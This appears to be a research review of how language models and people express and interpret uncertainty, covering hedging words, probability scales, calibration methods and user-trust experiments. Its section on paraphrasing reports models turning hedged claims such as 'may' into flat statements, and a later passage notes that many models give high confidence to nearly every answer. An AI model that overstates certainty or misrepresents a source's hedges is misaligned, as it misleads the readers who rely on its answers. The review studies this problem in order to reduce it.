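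Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a probability, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original probability by an average of 4.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four smaller models had average errors above 25 points, the error they would have had by answering "50%" every time. The best models evidently match words to probabilities fairly consistently, so errors in that matching can't be the only cause of their poor hedging.

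Choosing words to describe a probability is harder in a realistic setting. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about floods, cancer and other events, and asked them to choose a description from a fixed list. The models usually repeated their choice when they saw the same prediction again, but their choices didn't reliably follow the size of the probability, even when they were given the exact figures. Most of the models were small, though the set included GPT-5.4.

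A model's own knowledge can also affect how it interprets someone else's uncertainty. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was. Seven of the models gave answers closer to the typical human answer than the average participant did.

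The next test used general-knowledge claims, some true and some false. The question is what Maria believes, so her "likely" should mean the same whether the claim is true or false. But the six best models gave readings 7 points lower on average when the claim was false. For "possible", the gap was almost 50 points. People's readings differed much less.

The researchers saw the same effect when they asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies, each of which described its finding as "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are to blame for climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. The weaker headline may spare readers a false belief, but readers can't tell from either one how sure the scientists were.

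### When "may" becomes "is"

People often ask assistants to paraphrase or simplify a text, and expect them to keep its hedges. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models do this with scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. In one example, a report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

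A language model compared each original with its rewrite and judged which sounded more certain. The researchers checked its judgments against those of 129 people. The people agreed with one another only weakly, but the model's judgments matched their average judgment better than a typical individual's did.

Five models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of scientific findings when they paraphrased them. Changes were more common when the researchers asked for a rewrite in the style of a newspaper:

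| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite. Journalistic style explains only part of the change. By the same measure, human-written news articles about these findings changed the certainty of 24% of them, although the writers may have had more context and different aims.

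Models preserved the certainty of radiology sentences better, perhaps because these describe one patient rather than general facts found in training data. But the changes accumulated when a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. Someone who asks for a summary, then a simpler version, then a shorter one could lose a hedge without ever seeing it.

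Belem and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's support for a claim and how it changed the claim's certainty, although the earlier result with "possible" suggested there might be one. Telling the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original level of certainty reduced changes in certainty in the newspaper rewrites from 64% to 42%. It also made increases and decreases about equally common, which removed the overall bias but still left many individual sentences wrong.

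### Training a model to hedge

If a model's repeated answers reveal doubt that its wording leaves out, researchers can use those answers to teach it better wording. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their version of this Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They build each training example in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
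2. Split it into separate claims (they skipped this for short answers, which nearly always contain one claim).
3. Measure the model's confidence in each claim by checking it against other sampled answers to the same question.
4. Choose a hedge that fits this confidence, using a table based on the averages by Vogel and colleagues.
5. Rewrite the answer to include the hedge.

With ten sampled answers, for example, each is checked against the other nine. If eight of the nine don't contradict "Woody Allen", the confidence is 0.89, which the table lists as "very likely". The training answer becomes "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*." Thousands of such examples, which can be made without anyone supplying correct answers, train the model to produce the hedges without resampling.

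Training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on trivia questions, while simply asking for hedges gave 0.58. Accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions. Answering "about even" every time would score 0.75, almost as high as the trained model, but the trained model used hedges from "impossible" to "certain". The same mix of hedges would score about 0.63 if shuffled at random among the answers, so the training did put them in roughly the right places.

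The wording could still confuse readers. When the researchers asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This was its best guess, but a reader could easily take it as a denial. The same problem could arise with the 34% of its answers to the main set of trivia questions that used "impossible". The table also assigns "likely" to confidences of 55% to 70%, although the average reader takes the word to mean about 73%. And because the method matches hedges to the consistency of a model's answers, it teaches the model to describe a mistake as "certain" if the model repeats it reliably.

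Prompting takes fewer resources than training. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses prompts that describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty. Eikema and colleagues describe the gains as slight. Gani and colleagues found that such prompts made almost no difference to faithfulness in reasoning models. When Liu and Cohan tried one on four models, the average confidence behind different hedges became even more similar.

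Another option is to leave the model unchanged and revise the hedging in its answers afterwards. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. Language models first estimate how confident an answer sounds, and a formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong adjusts that estimate toward the real accuracy. The program then looks up hedges that sound about that confident, and another model adds them to the answer. Across five open models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used to fit the formula.

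This method learns from marked answers, so it can add doubt to a mistake the model makes consistently, which Faithful Uncertainty Tuning can't. But someone has to supply the marked answers. For both methods, language models judged how confident the finished answers sounded, so a reader who takes "possible" to mean 37% may get less benefit than the scores suggest.

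## Words compared with numbers

When an assistant writes "80% confident" instead of "likely", readers don't have to translate a word into a number. They can also compare numbers easily, since 80% is clearly higher than 70%, while they disagree about whether "could" or "might" is stronger. And anyone can check whether answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. If answers marked "likely" are right only 55% of the time, it isn't clear that the label was wrong. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) mentions an old suspicion that some experts prefer words because nobody can easily prove a worded estimate wrong.

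Words are natural and quick to use, and they don't imply more precision than the speaker has. A figure like "73%" suggests a measurement, so "probably" is more honest when a speaker has only a rough sense of being right. Ho and colleagues note that people may avoid exact figures for this reason. They also point out that numbers leave some room for interpretation, since a reader can take "80%" to mean exactly, about, at least or at most 80%.

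Words may be closer than numbers to how people think about chances in daily life. Windschitl and Wells compared words and numbers as ways of asking people how uncertain they were, and found that answers in words better predicted what people intended to do. They suggest that numbers prompt deliberate, rule-based reasoning, while words allow more intuitive thinking. But their participants were describing their own uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that readers make better decisions when they read uncertainty expressed in words.

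### People prefer to give words and receive numbers

Several studies, including one by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues in 1993, found that people on average prefer to express probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Mandel and Irwin, who review these studies, call this a paradox, though it makes sense if people prefer what takes less effort, since words are easier to produce and numbers are easier to interpret. In practice, speakers usually use words. In one study that Mandel and Irwin cite, 99.9% of the probability forecasts in the US National Weather Service's tweets used words.

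Assistants learn to write from human text, so when they hedge in words, they may be copying a habit that suits writers rather than readers.

However, *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* (2019) says past research gives no clear-cut answer about which format people prefer, and proposes that the preference depends on the kind of uncertainty. Under this hypothesis, people use words for doubt about their own knowledge and numbers for chances they can see in a set of outcomes, such as 20 rainy days in 100. An assistant's doubt about the capital of Mauritania is doubt about its own knowledge, so a percentage might seem odd there even to someone who likes percentages in a weather forecast.

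### Official scales for hedging words

Some organizations keep using words but define them with numbers. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which US intelligence agencies follow, gives each of seven phrases a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and NATO each have their own scale. The table shows the four phrases that researchers have tested most, though NATO uses "highly" in place of "very".

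| Phrase | ICD 203 | IPCC | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Over 66% | 60–90% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Under 33% | 10–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", while climate scientists and NATO officers call it only "likely". Ho and colleagues found that the scale used by Britain's Defence Intelligence differed from the American one on every phrase and had no term for some probabilities, such as those between 85% and 90%.

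The IPCC's ranges also overlap. "Likely" officially covers every chance above 66%, including those above 90%, which also qualify as "very likely". A reader could reasonably assume that "likely" stops at 90%, because a scientist who believed the chance was 95% would presumably have written "very likely".

### Four ways to show readers the scale

A scale helps only if readers know about it. *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting the ICD 203 scale on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Everyone read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant.

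One group saw the official range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A second could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and a third could click a link to the full table. The fourth saw only the words. The researchers then measured how far each person's range, from L₁ to U₁, overlapped with the official range, from L₂ to U₂:

overlap = [min(U₁, U₂) − max(L₁, L₂)] / [max(U₁, U₂) − min(L₁, L₂)]

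If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

| How readers saw the scale | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |
| By moving the mouse over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Through a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
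| Not at all | 32% | 59% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked it, and those who did clicked for an average of two sentences out of eight. About as many people used the mouse-over version, even though the instructions pointed it out, and they used it for four or five sentences. Among people who used these features at least once, the overlap was 44% for the link and 49% for the mouse-over version, still well below the overlap for the brackets.

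So defining "likely" on an AI company's help page would probably have very little effect. Users would have even less reason to look up the definition than these participants, whose only task was to work out what the phrases meant.

Mandel and Irwin point out a flaw in the overlap score. Someone who thinks "even chance" means 45% to 55% agrees completely with a scale that sets it at 40% to 60%, but scores only 50% because their range is narrower. Mandel and Irwin propose counting the share of the reader's range that lies inside the official one, which would give this person 100%. When they reanalyzed the data this way, everyone's scores went up, but the effect of the format stayed the same.

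Writers can get used to adding numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that, from 2004 to 2011, tried putting numbers beside its phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first, partly because percentages might look scientifically calculated. According to the trial's author, the analysts got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments of probability.

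### Words, numbers or both

The bracketed version contains both a phrase and a range, so its success doesn't show whether the phrase contributes anything. Mandel and Irwin separated the two in an experiment with 1,202 people from Canada and the United States. Participants read an intelligence analyst's forecast of how likely it was that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, die. The analyst gave the likelihood as a phrase from NATO's scale ("likely" or "unlikely"), the phrase with its range, or the range alone. Participants had seen the scale beforehand, and the forecast stayed on the screen while they estimated the probability the analyst meant.

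| Format | Best estimates inside the official range | Average overlap (new score) | Answered exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 40% | 40% | 23% |
| Phrase and range | 69% | 72% | 6% |
| Range only | 69% | 75% | 3% |

Adding the phrase to the range made no significant difference. The number did all the work.

Many people who saw only a phrase seem to have given up on turning it into a number. Their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. One in nine gave 50%, or very nearly 50%, as their lowest, best and highest estimates. These participants scored no worse than others on a test of basic numeracy, and Mandel and Irwin think that some people can't easily connect such phrases with numbers. The scenario may have exaggerated the problem, since a forecast about half of the civilians brings 50% to mind. In the large surveys, where people saw the phrase alone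 or in neutral sentences, very few readers put "likely" as low as 50%.

Almost a third of the people who could see "60% - 90%" or "10% - 40%" on the screen still gave a best estimate outside that range. Some were probably careless, and others may have given their own opinion of the civilians' chances instead of the forecaster's, because readers don't always keep the two separate.

Adding a phrase to a number can make the number harder to understand. Mandel and Irwin describe an earlier experiment on the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some people read that a side effect was "common" and might affect up to 1 in 10 patients, while others read only the figure. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the group that saw "common" overestimated it by far more. In everyday English, something that happens to one person in ten isn't common, so the word led readers to expect a higher risk than the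 number beside it. An assistant that writes "likely (60%)" probably avoids this problem, because 60% is within the ordinary range for "likely".

### Building a scale from the way readers use the words

Committees wrote the official scales, usually without testing how readers understood the words. Ho and colleagues instead built a scale from readers' own usage. For each of the IPCC's four most common phrases, they averaged the membership functions of more than 300 Americans, which show how well a phrase fits each probability. They then cut the scale wherever one phrase began to fit better than its neighbor. A second, simpler method used only participants' best estimates and cut the scale where the curves for neighboring phrases crossed.

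The first method put "very unlikely" at 0–15%, "unlikely" at 15–40%, "likely" at 40–75% and "very likely" at 75–100%. The researchers tested this scale against the best estimates that people in other countries gave when reading sentences from IPCC reports. In Britain, 50% of the estimates fell inside its ranges, and in Australia 45% did. For the IPCC's own scale, the figures were 27% and 25%, even though participants had access to that scale and not to the new one.

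They repeated the exercise for intelligence work, building a scale from Canadian analysts' answers and testing it on 27 British analysts. On average, the new scale matched 79% of the British analysts' readings, compared with 53% for the official American scale and 56% for the official British one. The simpler method matched 58%, little better than the official scales.

Part of the improvement comes from wider ranges at the ends of the scale. A range of 75% to 100% will include more readings of "very likely" than one that starts at 90%, but it is less informative. A climate scientist who is 97% sure needs a phrase that readers won't confuse with a 76% chance. Wintle and colleagues similarly suggest that organizations may have to reserve some words for the extremes.

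A scale built this way also depends on whose readings went into it. In the climate data, "likely" started at 40%, so a forecaster could use it for something that probably won't happen. Wintle and colleagues' participants put "likely" at about 73% on average, much like people in other surveys, while an earlier analysis of IPCC sentences found an average of 54%. People's views about climate change affected their answers in the earlier analysis, and the IPCC's open-ended ranges may have confused them. Ho and colleagues conclude that no single scale suits every subject, and recommend building one for each use. That is difficult for a general assistant, which might answer questions about climate, health and sport.

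### What people think "85% confident" means

Interviews about AI assistants suggest that a percentage's meaning is not obvious even when the reader sees it, although most of this research assumes it is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. The designs marked one reply as high confidence and another as low, using those labels, the figures 85% and 30%, or phrases such as "reliable sources agree".

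All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence measured. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during a single interview without seeming to notice.

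Each meaning calls for different behavior. Suppose an assistant gives a 20-sentence answer with the figure 85%. If this is the chance that the whole answer is right, most such answers contain no mistakes, and the reader has to decide whether a 15% risk is worth a search. If it is the share of the answer that is accurate, three sentences are wrong, and a careful reader should look for them. A reader who takes 85% as proof of checking has no reason to do anything. Two people can therefore agree on the number and still disagree about the answer, and a scale that matches words to number ranges does not address this problem.

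Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. A few objected that a percentage is vague when nobody explains where it came from. Several thought a label was enough for a simple question but wanted a number for a complex or medical one. Interviewees were much more forgiving of low confidence in a right answer than of high confidence in a wrong one. One said of a confident wrong answer, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

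Eight young people can show which interpretations exist but not how common they are. The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health questions, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for games and role-play. But when they checked an answer, they mostly searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common methods.

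Nearly everyone in the survey checked some answers and not others. Only 14 people always checked, and 39 never did. A good confidence signal could therefore be very useful, because it could help people decide which answers to check. The survey doesn't show whether they already choose well.

### Labels, percentages and trust

For the third part of the study, Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 American adults who used AI regularly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others were wrong. Wrong answers included advice to water the snake plant every day or to start the drug at five times the correct dose.

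Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a line beneath it that gave the confidence as a label ("high" or "low") or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw the same label in a more prominent speech bubble. Two more groups saw icons for the chatbot's sources, either alone or with a hedge or booster in the text, such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so it was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

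Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

Before participants learned whether the chatbot was right, they trusted it most when it gave its confidence as a label and least when it gave a percentage. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.13 standard deviations. Trust with either format was not significantly different from trust when the chatbot gave no confidence level. After participants found out whether it was right, the differences between formats disappeared. They then trusted a chatbot that had been right almost two standard deviations more than one that had been wrong.

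A useful confidence signal should raise trust when confidence is high and lower it when confidence is low. The average for each format combines both cases, so a higher average for labels doesn't show that they work better than percentages. Suppose, with made-up figures, that average trust was 3.9 for "85%" and 2.7 for "30%", compared with 3.6 for "high" and 3.4 for "low". Labels would have the higher overall average, 3.5 against 3.3, but trust would differ much more between strong and weak answers with percentages, by 1.2 points against 0.2.

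The comparison also depends on which figures stand for "high" and "low". "30%" means the answer is probably wrong, whereas "low confidence" can also describe an answer that is more likely right than wrong. People might have trusted a chatbot that showed 60% for its less confident answers more than one that labelled them "low confidence".

Comparing people's responses to high and low confidence is a better test, and those responses hardly differed. Across the formats with a confidence signal, average perceived accuracy was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the high-confidence group would give a higher rating than one from the low-confidence group only about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The gap didn't differ significantly between formats, so there is no evidence from this experiment that labels conveyed the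 difference better than percentages, or the reverse.

The gap between right and wrong answers was almost exactly the same, at 3.77 versus 3.62. People could barely spot errors such as a fivefold overdose or an overwatered houseplant, and they paid little attention to a signal that could have helped them.

Learning the truth lowered trust somewhat more after high confidence than after low, by an average of 0.57 compared with 0.41. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason for chatbots to err on the side of caution, because people lose more trust after a confident mistake than after a hesitant success. Part of the difference may reflect people's initial trust, since trust that begins higher has further to fall. A chatbot that always understates its confidence would also still give readers numbers that don't match its results.

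The experiment measured ratings, not reliance. Participants saw a single screenshot and didn't have to act on the answer, so they had little reason to weigh its stated confidence carefully. Someone who rates a "30%" answer 3.6 out of 5 for accuracy might still check it before acting on it.

### Worded and numeric confidence from language models

The choice between words and numbers also depends on which a model can produce more accurately. Eikema and colleagues trained a version of OLMo2 to predict its confidence directly as a number, and found it slightly more faithful than the versions that used words. They suggest that the numbers may simply have been easier to score, because researchers can compare a number directly with the model's confidence but need another model to judge how decisive a hedge sounds. So the small gap doesn't show that the model estimated its own confidence better when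 it used numbers.

The prompts that Tao and colleagues used illustrate the same difficulty. In one, they asked a model to finish its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, which a simple text search can find. In another, they asked it to convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging" the answer, and they then needed a trained program to turn each hedge into a score. Someone reading a hedged answer has to make that conversion unaided.

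Eikema and colleagues mention that a model that predicts numbers could also choose the hedge that suits each reader. If the model's confidence were 60%, it could write "likely" for Ben, who thinks the word best fits 60%, and something weaker for Ann, who thinks "likely" best fits 75%. This would keep the ease of words and remove much of the disagreement about what they mean, but the assistant would first have to learn how each user interprets them.

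Studies of how people respond to a model's confidence often compare stronger and weaker words and leave out numbers. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 people played Codenames, a game in which players connect words to a clue, with advice from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate.

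If moderate hedging works best at every level of accuracy, its benefit can't come from telling players when the advice is wrong. An assistant that always hedged moderately would have no discrimination, because its wording would be the same for right and wrong advice. Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first and balanced wording second. Moderate wording may also help more in a game where advice is only a suggestion than it does with a factual question, because players have to combine the advice with their own ideas.

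### Whether better numbers lead to different actions

Even an accurate number may have little effect on what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), using small neural networks rather than language models. The networks predicted either rain or loan repayment and gave their predictions only as percentages. In the first experiment, 150 people saw forecasts for 20 days and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity on each day. In the second, 175 people decided whether to approve each of 20 loans, with small bonuses for good decisions. Participants learned the real outcome after each decision.

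Some people saw the network's original percentages and others saw calibrated ones. Calibration cut the rain model's error from 0.089 to 0.008 and the loan model's from 0.064 to 0.006, but it didn't noticeably change people's trust or the correlation between the predictions and their actions. The original percentages were off by less than nine points on average, so the improvement may have been too small for participants to notice. Calibrating a badly overconfident assistant could have a larger effect.

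The researchers then tried adjusting the percentages to suit human psychology. According to prospect theory, a well-known account of how people make risky choices, people act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. A common formula for the weight people give to a stated probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

where a lower γ means more distortion. With γ at 0.71, the value an earlier international survey found for Americans, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. To make someone act as if a chance were 80%, a system would therefore have to display about 91%. Nizri and colleagues used an approximate version of this correction, which displays slightly more extreme figures.

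People's actions followed the corrected percentages more closely than the calibrated ones in both experiments. Their stated trust in the two was again about the same, which is a reason not to judge a format by trust ratings alone.

However, following a prediction more closely doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. The correction also makes every displayed number less accurate. Someone who compares the forecasts with the weather will find that it rains on about 80% of the days marked 91%, and someone who takes the figure at face value will be overconfident. It would be safer for an assistant to show the uncorrected number and let readers decide how much weight to give it, especially since they may also use it for other purposes, such as repeating it to someone else.

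### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies now publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version. One of them, "Express uncertainty", is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the document, while "Do not lie" is one level higher.

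In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for "high standards of honesty". An online guide to the constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, includes "truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive" in its summary of these standards.

An assistant can express uncertainty, or be calibrated, in either words or numbers. It could be calibrated in words by using "likely" only for answers that are right about as often as readers expect from that word. Calibration is the stricter requirement, because an assistant can express uncertainty in every answer without doing so accurately. But calibration doesn't require discrimination, which means expressing more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

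### When to use a word, a number or both

Numbers are better than words when the reader has a decision to make and the developer has evidence for the figure. If a reader should check any answer with less than a two-thirds chance of being right, "80%" is clearly above that threshold, but "likely" could mean a chance above or below it. Numbers also make it easier to compare several answers, such as three possible causes of a car fault.

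Without evidence that a model's percentages match how often it is right, hedging in words is more honest than giving a number. Many models that follow instructions give high confidence ratings to almost everything, so a "90%" from one of them looks like a measurement but is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. "I think so, but I'm not certain" at least avoids a claim the model can't support. Words are also good enough when little depends on the answer, or when the reader would do the same thing at 60% confidence as at 85%.

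Using a word and a number together makes most sense where readers expect a word, as in a medical or scientific summary. The number should be right beside the word, since people rarely open links or tables. Mandel and Irwin's results suggest that the word won't improve understanding, but it does little harm if its everyday meaning fits the number. Ho and colleagues also recommend using both, because different people prefer different formats and a writer can narrow the range when the evidence is good, as in "very likely, between 90% and 95%".

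The range has to be narrow enough to help the reader decide what to do. ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, which extends well below and well above the two-thirds cutoff. A reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" therefore still doesn't know whether to check the answer, even though the range makes the writer's meaning clear.

A percentage in any format should come with a brief explanation of what it measures. "About 8 in 10 answers like this one turn out to be right" is longer than "80% confident", but it is harder to mistake for the share of the text that is accurate or for proof that the assistant has checked its answer. Warren and colleagues recommend explanations of this kind, though their experiment didn't test one.

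## Whether hedges change reliance on wrong and right answers

Hedges usually make people accept fewer of an assistant's answers. Whether this helps them depends on which answers they stop accepting, so a useful experiment has to include both right and wrong answers and record what people do with each.

### Medical questions and an AI that was right half the time

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, which the researchers chose because most people wouldn't know the answers and a quick search wouldn't settle them. Participants could use any source they liked. Most also saw a response, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these responses from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

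The AI was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. Its responses had no hedges for 104 people. Another 92 people saw half of the responses open with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and 94 others saw half open with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The remaining 114 people had no AI. The researchers chose at random which responses to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

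| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer was right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
| Said they used the AI's answer | 77% | 65% | 72% | – |
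| Said they read the AI's sources | 75% | 86% | 82% | – |
| Said they searched the internet | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93% |

People without the AI gave the same answer as it did 58% of the time, so agreement alone doesn't prove that someone relied on the AI. The differences between groups are more informative. First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had effects about half as large, and none were statistically significant.

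Time and source use didn't differ significantly among the three groups with an AI. The self-reported figures for reading sources look too high. By a simple count, participants said they read the AI's sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people counted reading the list of links as reading the sources, and one participant wrote that a link's title was enough if it matched the AI's answer.

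First-person hedges led to the most right answers, but they also made people less willing to use the AI in future. People rated their willingness at an average of 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that chose its assistant's wording by these ratings would have rejected first-person hedges.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

The evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear" is weak. When the researchers compared the two kinds of hedge directly, only willingness to use the AI differed significantly. Within each group, they also compared answers that had a hedge with those that didn't. An asterisk marks a significant change.

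| | First-person: without → with hedge | Impersonal: without → with hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80% → 73% | 85% → 71%* |
| Said they used the AI's answer | 73% → 57%* | 80% → 63%* |
| Said they searched the internet | 23% → 34%* | 19% → 27% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.88 → 3.44* | 3.95 → 3.65* |
| Minutes per question | 2.00 → 2.19 | 1.84 → 2.23* |
| Final answer was right | 74% → 76% | 69% → 70% |

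Impersonal hedges lowered agreement with hedged answers more than first-person hedges did. Neither kind made people noticeably more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones, so the first-person group's higher accuracy can't have come only from the answers that began "I'm not sure".

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right helps to explain this. The table shows the share of final answers that were right.

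| What participants saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

People who sometimes saw "I'm not sure" rejected 44% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33% in both the group that saw impersonal hedges and the group that never saw hedges. Those who saw first-person hedges seem to have become more careful in general. If so, the hedges worked partly like the disclaimer tested by Bo and colleagues, which also helped without pointing to particular answers. But the researchers planned this comparison only as an exploration, and it rests on four wrong answers.

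The wording might matter because the two groups explained the hedges differently. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to limits of the AI itself, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52% versus 41%). Someone who thinks the AI is weak has a reason to doubt all its answers, rather than only its answer to a hard question.

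A few people gave explanations that would make a hedge easy to ignore. They thought the AI hedged to seem more human, to protect its credibility, or to avoid blame for medical advice.

### How hedges that carry no information can help

Readers can't use randomly placed hedges to identify wrong answers. The AI was right half the time, so if participants had switched to the opposite answer whenever they saw a hedge, they would have corrected as many mistakes as they introduced.

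Hedges seem to have led some people to use better sources. Participants without the AI were right 74% of the time, far more often than the AI. People reported more internet searches after a first-person hedge, and a search can show whether an answer is right even if the hedge doesn't. This would explain why hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones.

A hedge that makes readers ignore the AI and do their own research helps only if their research is more accurate than the AI. Suppose readers working alone have a 74% chance of finding the right answer. Ignoring an AI that is right 50% of the time would improve their chance by 24 points, but ignoring one that is right 90% of the time would reduce it by 16 points. Real readers would lose less, because they can keep the AI's answer in mind while they check it. When the AI was right but hedged, participants were right 83%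 to 89% of the time, compared with 78% without the AI.

If a highly accurate assistant hedged at random, its hedges would therefore mostly waste readers' time and would sometimes lead them to reject a right answer. Kim and colleagues warn that the AI's low accuracy and frequent, badly placed hedges may have affected their results. They also note that people might behave differently when asking about their own symptoms. Hedges reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. On the questions the AI got wrong, even people who saw a first-person hedge did worse than people who had no AI.

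### Hedges placed only on mistakes

An experiment with a picture puzzle shows what well-placed hedges can do. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a game in which a person describes the pieces of a pattern and an AI picks them out of 24 similar-looking ones. The person can't see which piece the AI has picked. The AI's messages often didn't help much, because it tended to repeat the person's description instead of giving its own.

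The researchers asked 210 people in the United Kingdom to take the place of the person giving instructions. They read a recorded game up to one of the AI's moves, then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI about it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece in only 36% of these moves. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
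|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Adding a description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without meaningfully reducing acceptance of right ones. The description worked by giving people evidence they could compare with what they had asked for; it didn't make the AI seem any less confident.

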